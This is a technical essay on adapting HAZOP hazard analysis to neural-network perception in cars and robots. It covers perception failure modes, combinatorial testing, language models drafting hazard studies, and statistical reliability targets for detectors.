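For a network, listing "incorrect interpretation" as the cause adds almost nothing to the deviation. The team learns that the system reported the wrong curvature because it misinterpreted the image, but not whether this will happen in low sun, on wet roads or next to a tram line. In Kletz's study, by contrast, an engineer could check the empty storage tank and the failed pump. The more specific entries also have gaps. None of the ten curvature rows mentions environmental factors, although snow that hides the lane markings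 would presumably spoil a curvature estimate too.

Elsewhere in the paper, Molloy and McDermid list five kinds of perception failure: the system doesn't recognise that a sensor has failed, doesn't detect an object, detects it but can't classify it and so rejects it, misclassifies it, or perceives something that isn't there. Putting these in the cause column would be an improvement, because failing to detect an object calls for a different fix from detecting it and then rejecting it. However, they still describe the error rather than the conditions that cause it.

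The worksheet would also be the same for any network with the same outputs. This makes it reusable, but means the study can't be used to distinguish a good detector from a bad one.

Test results can fill in some of the missing causes. Hawkins and colleagues tell the team to consider each component's known limitations. In their example, a passenger shuttle's cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight, so it may drive too close to the footpath. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) goes further with a method that learns, from a training dataset, a readable description of the conditions in which an object detector works reliably. A monitor then uses those conditions to predict unreliable detection on the road. Neither approach requires looking inside the network, and both could replace "incorrect interpretation" with a specific condition that an engineer can look for.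 However, they work only for conditions that somebody has recorded.

### Wrong outputs that look right

A plausibility check catches impossible values, but most wrong outputs from a network are possible values. The check would catch a negative distance to the car ahead, but it would miss a left-hand bend reported as a right-hand bend, because that output would be valid on another road. For SMIRK, "no pedestrian" is the correct output nearly all the time, so the braking module cannot detect when it is wrong.

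Networks often attach a confidence score to their outputs, such as 93% for a pedestrian, and a team might program the car to slow down when the score is low. Molloy and McDermid warn that these scores are usually not statistically sound and that models tend to be overconfident on inputs that were rare in training. The car may therefore fail to slow down in unusual situations, where a reliable score matters most.

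Hawkins and colleagues' guideword ERRONEOUS BUT CREDIBLE at least prompts the team to discuss believable errors, but it doesn't provide a way to detect them. Smith and colleagues' proposed structure for a safety argument has the same difficulty. In one branch, the system blocks any output that crosses a safety threshold. This branch explicitly assumes that the system can detect the crossing. When the error is believable, the system needs information from another source to do so, such as a map, a radar or a person.

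### Errors that several functions share

That other source helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time. In the lane-centring study, the markings, the car's position, its angle and the curvature each have their own rows, but all depend on the same forward-facing camera. If low sun washes out the image, several of these outputs could go wrong together. They might also agree with each other, and then a check between them would find nothing.

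A worksheet that takes one deviation at a time doesn't show that several outputs could fail together. The phrase repeated in the cause column, "incorrect interpretation", could have served as a warning, since a cause that appears in every row might affect every row at once. But the phrase doesn't identify which outputs would fail on the same image. SMIRK has a similar weakness, because its check for unfamiliar inputs uses the same camera image as the network it protects. The radar is separate, but the network examines only the places where the radar has detected something, so it never examines a pedestrian the radar misses.

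Molloy and McDermid concede that these systems may be prone to many such common failures and leave the subject for later work. They add that the failures interact in complicated ways, so their order and grouping can matter. Their evidence for this is a YouTube video of someone driving a car with blocked sensors, which raises the question but doesn't show how serious the problem is. They also analysed each type of sensor separately, on the grounds that cameras and radars fail differently. This is a reasonable first step, but someone then has to study the sensors together.

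### Are the findings obvious?

Molloy and McDermid argue that a HAZOP study is useful even when it identifies problems an experienced engineer might consider obvious, such as a car missing lane markings. They say that when a competent designer or supplier has already dealt with such a problem, the study confirms that the component is suitable. They also point out that problems of this kind still get into cars on the road, as with the Tesla that mistook the moon for a traffic light.

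The first part of this answer is sound. A written row gives a car maker something to check a supplier's component against, and the medical device shows that engineers do overlook obvious checks. The second part establishes that designers let these errors through, but not that a guideword study would have stopped them. Molloy and McDermid also chose their guidewords after looking at reported failures of perception systems, so it isn't surprising that the guidewords fit those failures. A fairer test would apply the method to a system whose failures nobody had yet seen, then compare the worksheet with what went wrong. When they published the paper, they had begun trying the method on a small delivery robot in a university building.

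## How the number of deviations grows with inputs and conditions

Molloy and McDermid's study of lane centring uses six parameters, ten guidewords and three kinds of road (motorway, main road and town), so a complete worksheet would have 180 rows. At ten minutes a row, a team could discuss them all in 30 hours. But two outputs can go wrong at once, and discussing all 16,110 pairs of rows would take about 2,700 hours. Molloy and McDermid warn of a "combinatorial explosion". The problem looks even worse for a learned component, because nobody could list all the inputs it might receive.

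### Counting the rows

For *P* parameters, *G* guidewords and *S* situations, the number of rows *N* and the number of ways to choose *k* of them are

$$N = P \times G \times S, \qquad \binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

With 180 rows, there are already 955,860 ways to choose three.

These totals include many combinations that can't happen. A car can't be on a motorway and in a town at once, and it can't report the same distance as both too long and too short. If the team pairs only deviations of different parameters on the same road, 4,500 pairs remain:

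$$S \binom{P}{2} G^2 = 3 \times 15 \times 100 = 4{,}500$$

Many single rows drop out too. Six parameters and ten guidewords allow 60 deviations, and Molloy and McDermid's camera tables contain 26.

Guiochet reports figures from three completed studies of robots that work close to people. The studies applied the guidewords to the conditions for each task and to the messages between person and robot.

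| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations that the analyst worked out in detail | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot with an arm (PHRIENDS) | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
| Walking aid for patients (MIRAS) | 993 | 297 | 16 |
| Factory robot that carries parts (SAPHARI) | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

Each study took one analyst less than half a month, which is at most about two minutes per deviation in the largest study. Guiochet reports no combinatorial explosion. The work stayed manageable partly because the analyst considered deviations one at a time, and partly because engineers had already written down the conditions, such as "the robot is in front of the patient". The analyst could ask what happens if that condition is false without working out which combinations of light, furniture and clothing would make the robot misjudge where the patient is.

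### Counting the inputs

A small network that reads handwritten digits might take pictures 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high, with 256 possible shades of grey for each pixel. The number of possible pictures is

$$256^{28 \times 28} = 256^{784} \approx 10^{1888}$$

A language model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens has *V*ⁿ possible prompts of *n* tokens. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most possible images look like static and most possible prompts are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

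A large number of inputs is not by itself a problem for guidewords, because HAZOP never required anyone to list inputs. The flow in a pipe can take infinitely many values, and the guideword MORE covers every value that is too high. In the same way, NO + report of a pedestrian covers every image in which SMIRK misses a pedestrian. Guidewords sort wrong outputs into a few classes, and the number of classes doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

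The explosion comes when the team fills in the cause column. For each deviation, someone has to work out its triggering conditions, the circumstances that make it happen. If the team lists *m* conditions, and condition *i* has *vᵢ* possible values, the number of combinations to consider for each deviation is

$$v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_m$$

Ten conditions with three values each, such as light, weather, clothing and posture, already give 59,049.

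Conditions combine in chemical plants too, but engineers know from the physics that they can ignore most of the combinations, such as those involving the colour of a pump's paint. Nobody can rule out in advance that the colour of a coat will affect a pedestrian detector. The network that recognised bears by the snow behind them depended on a condition an engineer would probably have left off the list.

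*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 cases from car makers' safety studies, all involving the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody requested. The cases differ in nine conditions, including the road layout, the weather, visibility, both vehicles' speeds and who else is on the road, and these conditions affect how serious the malfunction is. In one case, the car is slowing down from 40 km/h and a pedestrian is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that most drivers could still avoid the collision, which put the case at level B on the car industry's scale of safety requirements, where D is the strictest. If the collision had been very hard to avoid, the same malfunction would have been at level D.

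Computer-vision researchers have also tried listing the conditions directly. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, 2015) presents a public checklist of more than 900 hazards, made by applying guidewords to the scene and the camera instead of the output. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, NO + number of light sources means that the sensor records only noise. MORE + number of light sources has two rows, one for an overexposed image and one for a scene with too few shadows, which can confuse programs that rely on shadows. Nine experts took a year to make the list, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger.

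Six popular programs that estimate depth from a pair of cameras did worse on the listed hazards than on average, so the list does describe difficult conditions. Engineers can use it to see which hazards a test set leaves out. But 900 single hazards make 404,550 pairs, too many for nine experts to discuss in any reasonable time.

### When no named condition has changed

Adversarial examples are the hardest case for any list of conditions. They are inputs that someone has altered very slightly, in a pattern chosen to make a network give the wrong answer. A person usually can't see the difference.

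A simplified detector shows how this works. Suppose it multiplies each pixel *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ*, adds up the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is high enough. An attacker may change each pixel by at most *ε*. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative ones, so every change pushes the total down:

$$\text{fall in the total} = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

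A simple model might score an image of 100,000 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), by multiplying each pixel by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Changing every pixel by 0.004, about one shade in 256, in the direction that reduces the total lowers it by 4. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by only about 0.013. The chosen pattern has about 300 times the effect of random noise of the same size, so a team that tests a network by adding random noise could easily miss the problem. Real networks are more complicated, but many respond to very small changes in a similar enough way for the attack to work.

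An attacker can alter an image while barely changing the parameters a HAZOP team would name, such as the light, the weather, the distance and the pedestrian's coat. The team could add "largest change to any pixel" as a parameter and apply MORE to it, or use the guideword PERTURBED from HILLS, but either would produce only one general row about altered images. Even if the attacker can raise or lower each pixel by at most one shade, a 28-by-28 picture has up to 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, altered versions, and the row doesn't identify which are dangerous.

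That row can still lead to useful actions, such as protecting the connection between the camera and the network, or training the network on altered images. For a small enough network, a proof like DeepCert's proofs for fog could cover all the patterns at once. A road-safety team might also leave deliberate attacks to its security colleagues. But similar problems can occur without an attacker, as when the network in Burton and colleagues' example changed its answer between two ordinary video frames that looked the same to a person.

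### Broader rows and scenario classes

Molloy and McDermid suggest two ways to keep the worksheet manageable. One is to describe the system at a higher level. In their model, a car's speed can come from sources such as a drive-shaft sensor or satellite positioning, but the team studies "own speed" only once. This assumes that the differences between the sources don't affect what the team should do. The drive-shaft sensor may read too high when the wheels spin on ice, and the satellite signal may disappear in a tunnel. A single row for speed could leave out both conditions.

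They also suggest noting when a guideword repeats an earlier result. For example, LESS may add nothing after NO. Guiochet also found that different guidewords led to the same hazards, but doesn't consider this a problem because the aim is a list of hazards. Merging these rows is reasonable if they share causes as well as consequences. A car may leave its lane because it misses all the lane markings, likely due to snow, or because it misses one, likely due to worn paint. If the team merges these rows, it should keep both causes.

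A team can also group the conditions into scenario classes, such as "adult crossing a dry rural road at dusk", and study a few examples of each. This assumes that the network treats everything in a class roughly the same way. Chemical engineers make a similar assumption when they treat 8.0 bar and 8.1 bar as the same pressure, and they have good physical reasons for it. For a network, the two video frames are a counterexample, since any sensible scheme would put them in the same class. Smaller classes make the assumption safer but bring back the large number of cases that the team was trying to avoid.

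### Testing every pair of conditions

Combinatorial testing, a branch of software testing, reduces the number of examples needed. A covering array of strength *t* is a list of tests in which, for any *t* conditions, every combination of their values appears at least once. With *t* = 2, testers call this pairwise testing.

Suppose a pedestrian detector has to work in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, for people in three kinds of clothing and three postures. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. These nine tests cover every pair:

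| Test | Light | Clothing | Weather | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noon | Pale | Clear | Walking |
| 2 | Noon | Dark | Rain | In a wheelchair |
| 3 | Noon | Patterned | Fog | Crouching |
| 4 | Dusk | Pale | Rain | Crouching |
| 5 | Dusk | Dark | Fog | Walking |
| 6 | Dusk | Patterned | Clear | In a wheelchair |
| 7 | Night | Pale | Fog | In a wheelchair |
| 8 | Night | Dark | Clear | Crouching |
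| 9 | Night | Patterned | Rain | Walking |

Four conditions with three values each can be paired in six ways, and each pairing has nine combinations of values, so there are 54 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers six of them, so nine tests are just enough. The saving over testing every combination grows quickly with the number of conditions. Thirteen conditions with three values each have about 1.6 million combinations, but 15 tests can cover all the pairs of values.

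The nine tests leave out 72 of the 81 complete combinations and 72 of the 108 combinations of three values. One of the missing combinations of three values is a person in dark clothing at dusk in the rain. The tests include each pair of these conditions but never all three, so a network that fails only when all three occur together will pass every test. The team could cover every combination of three values with 27 tests, a third of the full 81.

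Pairwise testing assumes that each failure depends on only a few conditions. That assumption is often reasonable for conventional software, where faulty code may run only when one or two explicit "if" conditions are met. A neural network adds up small contributions from thousands of pixels, so there is less reason to expect its failures to depend on only two conditions. An adversarial example can depend on nearly every pixel in the image.

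The method also can't add a missing condition, so if nobody has listed mobility scooters under posture, none of the tests will include one. Each test needs more than one image, because the network could get one image right and the next one wrong.

### Language models as analysts

Language models could write the rows when there are too many for people to discuss. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that produces about 200 rows in 20 minutes. At that rate, the 4,500 pairs from the lane-centring study would take seven and a half hours. People would still have to check which rows were right, and Liang and Sin note that few industrial worksheets are available for comparison.

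Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, compared worksheets written by language models with an expert's. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments and a standard prompt. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. A worksheet can therefore closely resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. The safeguards the models listed also relied too heavily on procedures for people to follow.

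Those models are now old, and newer ones can produce much better rows. In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 design an ammonia plant and draft its HAZOP study, which cost about $12. For overheating in a furnace, the agents identified a temperature controller that reads low as a cause. As one would want from an engineer, they didn't count that controller's own alarm as a safeguard, since it would fail along with the controller, and they proposed an independent trip.

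One good row doesn't show that the rest are good, though, and no HAZOP team has reviewed the study. The agents that reviewed the work used the same model as the agents that wrote it. A separate session planted 12 faults without seeing the rules behind the automated checks on the whole design, and the checks found only 4. They raised no warning when someone changed a valve to fail open. Schweidtmann also points out that making ammonia from natural gas is among the best-documented processes in chemical engineering. The failures of a particular image network are much less likely to be documented.

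Language models have had more trouble with combinations of conditions than with single ones. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on sensor readings. The models were nearly perfect when one reading exceeded its limit, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high and each was still below its limit.

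Wu and colleagues tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on their car cases. Given three worked examples, all nine scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. The best score for describing how the hazard arises in the particular situation was 0.20. The models often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. A few simple hand-written rules did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at judging whether a driver could avoid the harm.

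The score of 0.20 may be a little too low. In one of the published errors, the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road, but the scenario as printed doesn't, so the model may have lost marks over a detail it wasn't given. The same answer also left out the 33-metre gap to the car ahead, which the scenario included.

### Generating hazards from attributes

A program can make the combinations explicit instead of relying on the model to think of them. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for household robots. The system takes an instruction, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing, picks out the main elements and looks up their attributes in expert-written rules. For example, a child moves suddenly and unpredictably, and a delivery has to stay stable. A language model then has to explain how up to three of these risk factors could cause harm together.

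In the soup example, the model found that an emergency stop to avoid the child could spill the soup and scald them. The resulting requirement limits how hard the robot may brake while carrying something hot. A worksheet with separate rows for "robot fails to stop" and "robot spills soup" could miss this conflict, because braking hard to prevent the first makes the second more likely.

Chen and colleagues turned 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios. Three people scored a sample of 108 without knowing which method had produced each one. For uncovering rare risks, they gave ARGOS 7.26 out of 10, compared with 6.43 for a language model without the attributes and 5.29 for one told to reason through the physics step by step. The step-by-step version tended to repeat itself, in one case describing slipping six times. A language model used as a judge also ranked ARGOS first, but its scores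 were about 1.5 points higher than the human scores.

These scores measure the quality of the generated scenarios, but a set of excellent scenarios could still omit most of the hazards. The number of combinations also grows with the number of risk factors, and ten factors give 175 groups of one, two or three. The system can't use an attribute that the experts left out of the rules, and experts know much less about which attributes of a street scene will confuse a particular network than about familiar hazards such as spilling soup or running children.

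Engineers can check the deviations a language model suggests for a pedestrian detector by running the detector. If the language model suggests dark clothing, dusk and a wet road, a simulator can produce hundreds of such scenes, and the engineers can count how many pedestrians the detector misses. They can't use this kind of trial and error on a chemical plant. For the detector, invalid suggestions take up some computing time instead of a team's afternoon, provided that the simulated scenes are realistic enough.

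People should probably write their own list of hazards before they read the model's. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI-written analysis will spend an estimated 60% to 70% of their effort checking it and will look less for hazards it left out. The argument is theoretical, but the precaution takes little extra effort. Suppose the team would find 70% of the hazards alone and the model 40%. If their misses are independent, the combined list misses 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. If the team reads the model's list first and overlooks the same hazards, it loses much of the benefit of combining the lists.

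## Error rates in place of single deviations

A row in a HAZOP worksheet describes an event with a cause and a safeguard. In Kletz's study, the transfer pump stops because its motor has failed, an alarm sounds, and someone repairs the motor. If a pedestrian detector normally misses the pedestrian in 1% of images, a single miss leaves nothing to repair. The row for NO + report of a pedestrian is then true of the detector every day it is in use. The team would learn more from how often the misses happen, in what conditions, and how many occur consecutively.

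### Errors without a fault

In Pumfrey's outline, the team drops a deviation if it can't find a plausible cause. That filter removes very few deviations from a learned component's worksheet. The National Academies find that such components have significant error rates, partly because sensors don't capture everything and because learning is statistical. They expect designers to choose an accuracy target by weighing the cost of collecting more data against the cost of handling the errors elsewhere in the system.

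Pumps have failure rates too, but many of the safeguards in a HAZOP worksheet work by detecting a change in the pump, and nothing in a neural network changes when it misses a pedestrian.

It may also seem odd to give a failure rate to something that always gives the same answer to the same image. In civil aviation, engineers set numerical limits on failures for hardware but not for software. As Pai explains, the industry's guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and ask for more rigorous development where a failure would do more harm. A rate still makes sense for a trained network, because the chance lies in which images it receives:

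$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

The error rate is the sum of Pr(*x*)**1**_f(*x*) over all images *x*, where **1**_f(*x*) is 1 if the network *f* gets image *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr(*x*) is how often that image turns up in use. The rate therefore depends on road conditions as well as the network. The same weights could have a much higher error rate in December than in June.

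### Five misses in a row

Suppose SMIRK's network misses a pedestrian in 1% of images, and the braking module releases the brakes after five misses in a row. At ten images a second and 70 km/h, the car travels nearly 10 metres in that time. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that five given images are all misses is

$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$$

or 1 in 10 billion. But consecutive images show the same coat in the same light, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. If each miss persists into the next image with probability 0.9, the chance is

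$$0.01 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.66%, which is some 66 million times higher. The network still misses 1% of images overall. Its misses just come in runs that last ten images on average.

The car must get through a whole four-second encounter, which is 40 images, so a run of five misses could begin at many points. The table adds a third network, which misses the same 1% of pedestrians in every image and always detects the others.

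| How the misses occur | Five given images are all misses | Five misses in a row somewhere in 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 280 million |
| Each persists with probability 0.9 | 0.66% | About 2.9% |
| The same 1% of people every time | 1% | 1% |

All three networks would score 99% on a test that counts images. Per encounter, the second does worse than the third because its misses affect more people. But if the third misses a person, it never detects them, however long the encounter lasts.

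Persistence also makes it less effective to have the braking module tolerate more misses. Raising the limit from five to ten would lower the chance of misses defeating the module only from 0.66% to 0.39%, whereas with independent misses the chance would be 10⁻²⁰.

The same assumption, that errors are independent, can make a requirement look easy to meet. In Pai's aircraft example, the safety assessment allows the sign detector a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and a program confirms a sign once the network detects it in enough of 12 images. Suppose the program needs six detections. If the misses are independent, the network can miss the sign in about 12% of images and stay within the limit. If fog hides the sign in either all 12 images or none, a network with the same 12% miss rate fails to report 12% of signs, 600 times the limit.

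Real detectors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. In Burton and colleagues' example, the network's output changed between two frames that looked the same to a person, so misses don't always persist.

### What INTERMITTENT leaves out

The network with independent misses and the network with persistent misses would get the same row for Molloy and McDermid's guideword INTERMITTENT, with the same cause and consequence. The guideword names the problem, but the team can't tell from the row whether a dangerous run of misses will happen once a week or practically never.

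Engineers can find out from video by measuring what share of the images that follow a miss are also misses. A result near 1% suggests independence, and a result near 90% suggests the persistent network. A test set of unrelated photographs can't provide this figure, however large.

Borg and colleagues built something like this into SMIRK's requirements. Both networks would easily stay under the limit of 7% on missed pedestrians within 50 metres. But SMIRK's network must also miss a pedestrian no more than once in at least 99% of five-image sequences. The network with independent misses would miss more than once in about 0.1% of sequences, and the persistent one in about 1.2%, so the persistent one would narrowly fail.

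In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) generalize such sequences as hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with the perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For a car waiting to turn left, the errors are missed or misplaced detections that would make it pull out in front of oncoming traffic. Engineers work out the exact sequence by analysis and experiment, then set separate limits on how often the scenario and the errors may occur.

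*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies their approach to a stopped car ahead. The tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. For the persistent network above, the chance of missing the car in all of 14 given images is about 0.25%. A HAZOP team that writes INTERMITTENT in a worksheet row could likewise ask how long a dangerous run of failures is and how probable it is.

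### What an average hides

An overall error rate is a weighted average:

$$e = \sum_g w_g\, e_g$$

where *w_g* is the share of encounters in group *g* and *e_g* is the error rate in that group. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and half of those in dark clothing at dusk. If the second group makes up 1% of encounters, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50%, which is almost exactly 1%. If that group grows to 10% of encounters in winter, the overall rate rises to about 5.5%, although nobody has touched the network.

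The groups with high error rates are often small, because training favours common cases. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that does well at the university hospital that supplied its training data, then does worse at a hospital that treats mostly veterans.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a small wheeled robot to recognise five traffic signs, once normally and once with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network harder to fool. They scored both versions by average precision on test images, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed signs and false reports.

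| Sign | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Park | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Cycle | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Cross | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| One-way | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Someone who saw only the 0.80 would know that adversarial training had reduced accuracy, but not that most of the loss was on one-way signs.

The National Academies recommend a catalogue of driving scenarios with a separate error limit for each, stricter where an error would do more harm. Training can then penalise errors more heavily in the scenarios with stricter limits. This is a big change from the usual practice of testing on whatever mix of images the engineers collected, and it requires someone to decide which scenarios go in the catalogue.

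### The rule of three

Suppose a detector gets through *n* encounters without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, engineers who observe 300 encounters without a failure can put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate with 95% confidence. For a bound of one in a million, they need three million encounters without a failure. If 100 test cars each met 100 pedestrians a day, that would take 300 days, and a single failure would raise the number of encounters needed to about 4.7 million.

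A detector that only just meets the target will also usually fail the test. Even a detector with a true failure rate of one in two million has only about a 22% chance of completing three million encounters without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a detector needs a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the target.

Counting images instead of encounters makes the task look much easier than it is, because 40 images of the same pedestrian are not 40 independent trials. Three million images take only 83 hours to record at ten images a second. At 40 images each, they cover 75,000 encounters, which puts the bound at 1 in 25,000 per encounter.

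The encounters also have to be representative. Three million encounters with adults at noon would provide almost no evidence about the error rate at dusk. To show that the rate is below 1% for each of the 81 combinations of light, clothing, weather and posture in the pairwise example, the team needs 24,300 error-free encounters. Some of those 81 bounds could still be wrong, since each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The team also has to restart the count, at least in principle, when engineers retrain the network.

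A simulator can produce millions of encounters, but the results apply to the road only as far as the simulated scenes resemble it. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, so it does not face this problem. Another way to reduce testing is to split the target failure rate between safeguards. If the driver fails to brake in 1 of 100 emergencies, the network could miss 1 in 10,000 and together they would still meet the target of one failure in a million. The engineers would then need only 30,000 encounters without a miss. This calculation assumes that the driver and the network fail independently, but darkness can impair both.

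### From a worksheet row to a reliability target

Dong and colleagues set out a full procedure for deriving a number for the network from a HAZOP study. Their main case is a simulated underwater vehicle like the one in Qi and colleagues' study. This vehicle also inspects pipes and other equipment before it docks, and its YOLOv3 network recognises six kinds of object.

The team starts with what the people responsible for the vehicle want it to do, which is to miss no important equipment, hit nothing, keep a safe distance and dock safely. The team then runs a HAZOP study on the data that flows between the vehicle's components. In one row, they apply "wrong value" to the flow from object detection to path planning. The cause is a misclassification, and the consequences include erratic navigation and collision. The mitigations include acoustic guidance, keeping a greater distance when the network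 is uncertain, and setting a minimum reliability for recognising critical objects. If a mitigation creates a new safety requirement, the team repeats the study.

A HAZOP row can have several causes and several consequences, so Dong and colleagues next write out each path as a chain of events, from the misclassification to the loss of safe distance. They join the chains into a fault tree, a diagram that shows how small failures combine into a large one. An AND gate means that all the failures below it have to happen, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. For independent failures with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂,

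$$P_{\text{AND}} = p_1 p_2, \qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Engineers can work up the tree to calculate the probability of the accident, or start with a tolerable probability and work down to calculate how much each component may contribute. The network's reliability target is the probability allotted to it.

That calculation needs a target failure rate for the whole vehicle. Dong and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of human divers and remote operators, but find too little data to set one. Their plot of the vehicle's estimated failure rate therefore shows how the two training methods compare, but not whether either is good enough. The average precision for the docking cage is more worrying, because the vehicle has to find the cage to dock. It was 0.91 after normal training and 0.71 after adversarial training, the lowest of the six objects.

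### Estimating the network's failure rate

To estimate the probability that the network misclassifies a random input, Dong and colleagues use an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The estimate has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that everything in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate from collected data how often inputs from each cell will occur.
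3. Sample inputs from each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add up the results, along with a measure of the uncertainty.

The fourth step takes the same weighted average as before, but over tiny cells instead of groups such as "dark clothing at dusk". In a toy problem with points on a square, the estimated failure rate over 62,500 cells was 0.49%. Weighting every cell equally would have lowered the estimate to 0.30%, because the network made more of its mistakes where points were common.

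The paper gives an upper confidence bound of 0.4899% for the toy problem, barely above the estimate. Its formula and printed variance give a bound of about 0.88%. The printed bound matches the formula if the "variance" is a standard deviation, so the variance column is probably mislabelled.

Images have far too many cells to visit, so for these Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the profile from those, and sample small regions around real images. The results can differ greatly from an ordinary test:

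| Images and training | Errors on the test set | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

On the photographs, the normally trained network does better than the adversarially trained one on the test set but worse on the estimate, because the estimate includes slightly altered copies of each photograph and the normally trained network gets many of those wrong. Which figure matters depends on whether a camera would produce such alterations. Dong and colleagues assume that every input in a cell is equally likely, and they acknowledge that this assumption needs justifying for each application.

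The paper lists seven assumptions. The most important for a safety team is that the collected data represents the operational profile. The paper acknowledges that it often doesn't, because engineers tend to collect balanced training data, with as many unusual objects as common ones. It suggests reweighting the data using expert knowledge or records from similar products, and updating the profile while the system runs. Updating the profile is easier than it sounds because it needs only unlabelled images, but the profile still won't cover roads the car has never driven on.

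The method also assumes that the network's most common answer is correct in cells that contain no labelled data. If the network consistently misclassifies people on mobility scooters, and no labelled example falls in those cells, the method counts its errors as correct answers. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest paying people to label such cells.

The estimate also leaves out consecutive misses. To keep the inputs independent, Dong and colleagues count only the first image in which each object appears, and they leave tracking from image to image for later work. Their method would therefore give the same failure rate to a detector that loses pedestrians for a second at a time and one that never loses them after the first image.

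### Right once and right every time

The difference between an average and a run also shows up in the newest language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

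The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variations in a question family, their average fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least once in four tries, so they didn't lack the ability. A much less consistent model could solve nearly every family at least once but only 18.6% of them consistently.

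A HAZOP requirement that a model "can read a sign" would hide this problem, since all of the top five models can. An engineer who needs the model to read a thousand signs in a row has to ask for the consistency figure. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

These percentages don't predict how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in trials, so the exam is harder for models than typical work. Comparing results from one try with results from many is more useful, because both figures come from the same questions.

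### Choosing what to measure

A failure rate is only as useful as the definition of failure behind it. The toy problem's 0.49% counts every misclassification. If the points stood for traffic lights, calling a red light green could kill someone and calling a green light red would mostly cause a delay, so a safety team would want separate rates. Guidewords are good at making such distinctions. For SMIRK, a team could turn the rows of its worksheet into measurements like these, with illustrative limits:

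| Guideword | What to count | Limit | Clean record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | Pedestrians in the car's path whom the network never reports | 1 in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 encounters |
| INTERMITTENT | Encounters with five or more misses in a row | 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 encounters |
| LATE | First report with less than three seconds left | 1 in 100 encounters | 300 encounters |
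| OTHER THAN | Full braking for something that isn't a pedestrian | 1 in a million kilometres | 3 million kilometres |

The last row uses distance because false braking can happen at any time, not only when a pedestrian is present. Someone still has to justify each limit, and a fault tree is a reasonable way to do it. The list of guidewords and conditions also has to contain the right entries, since unlisted hazards need a different kind of estimate.

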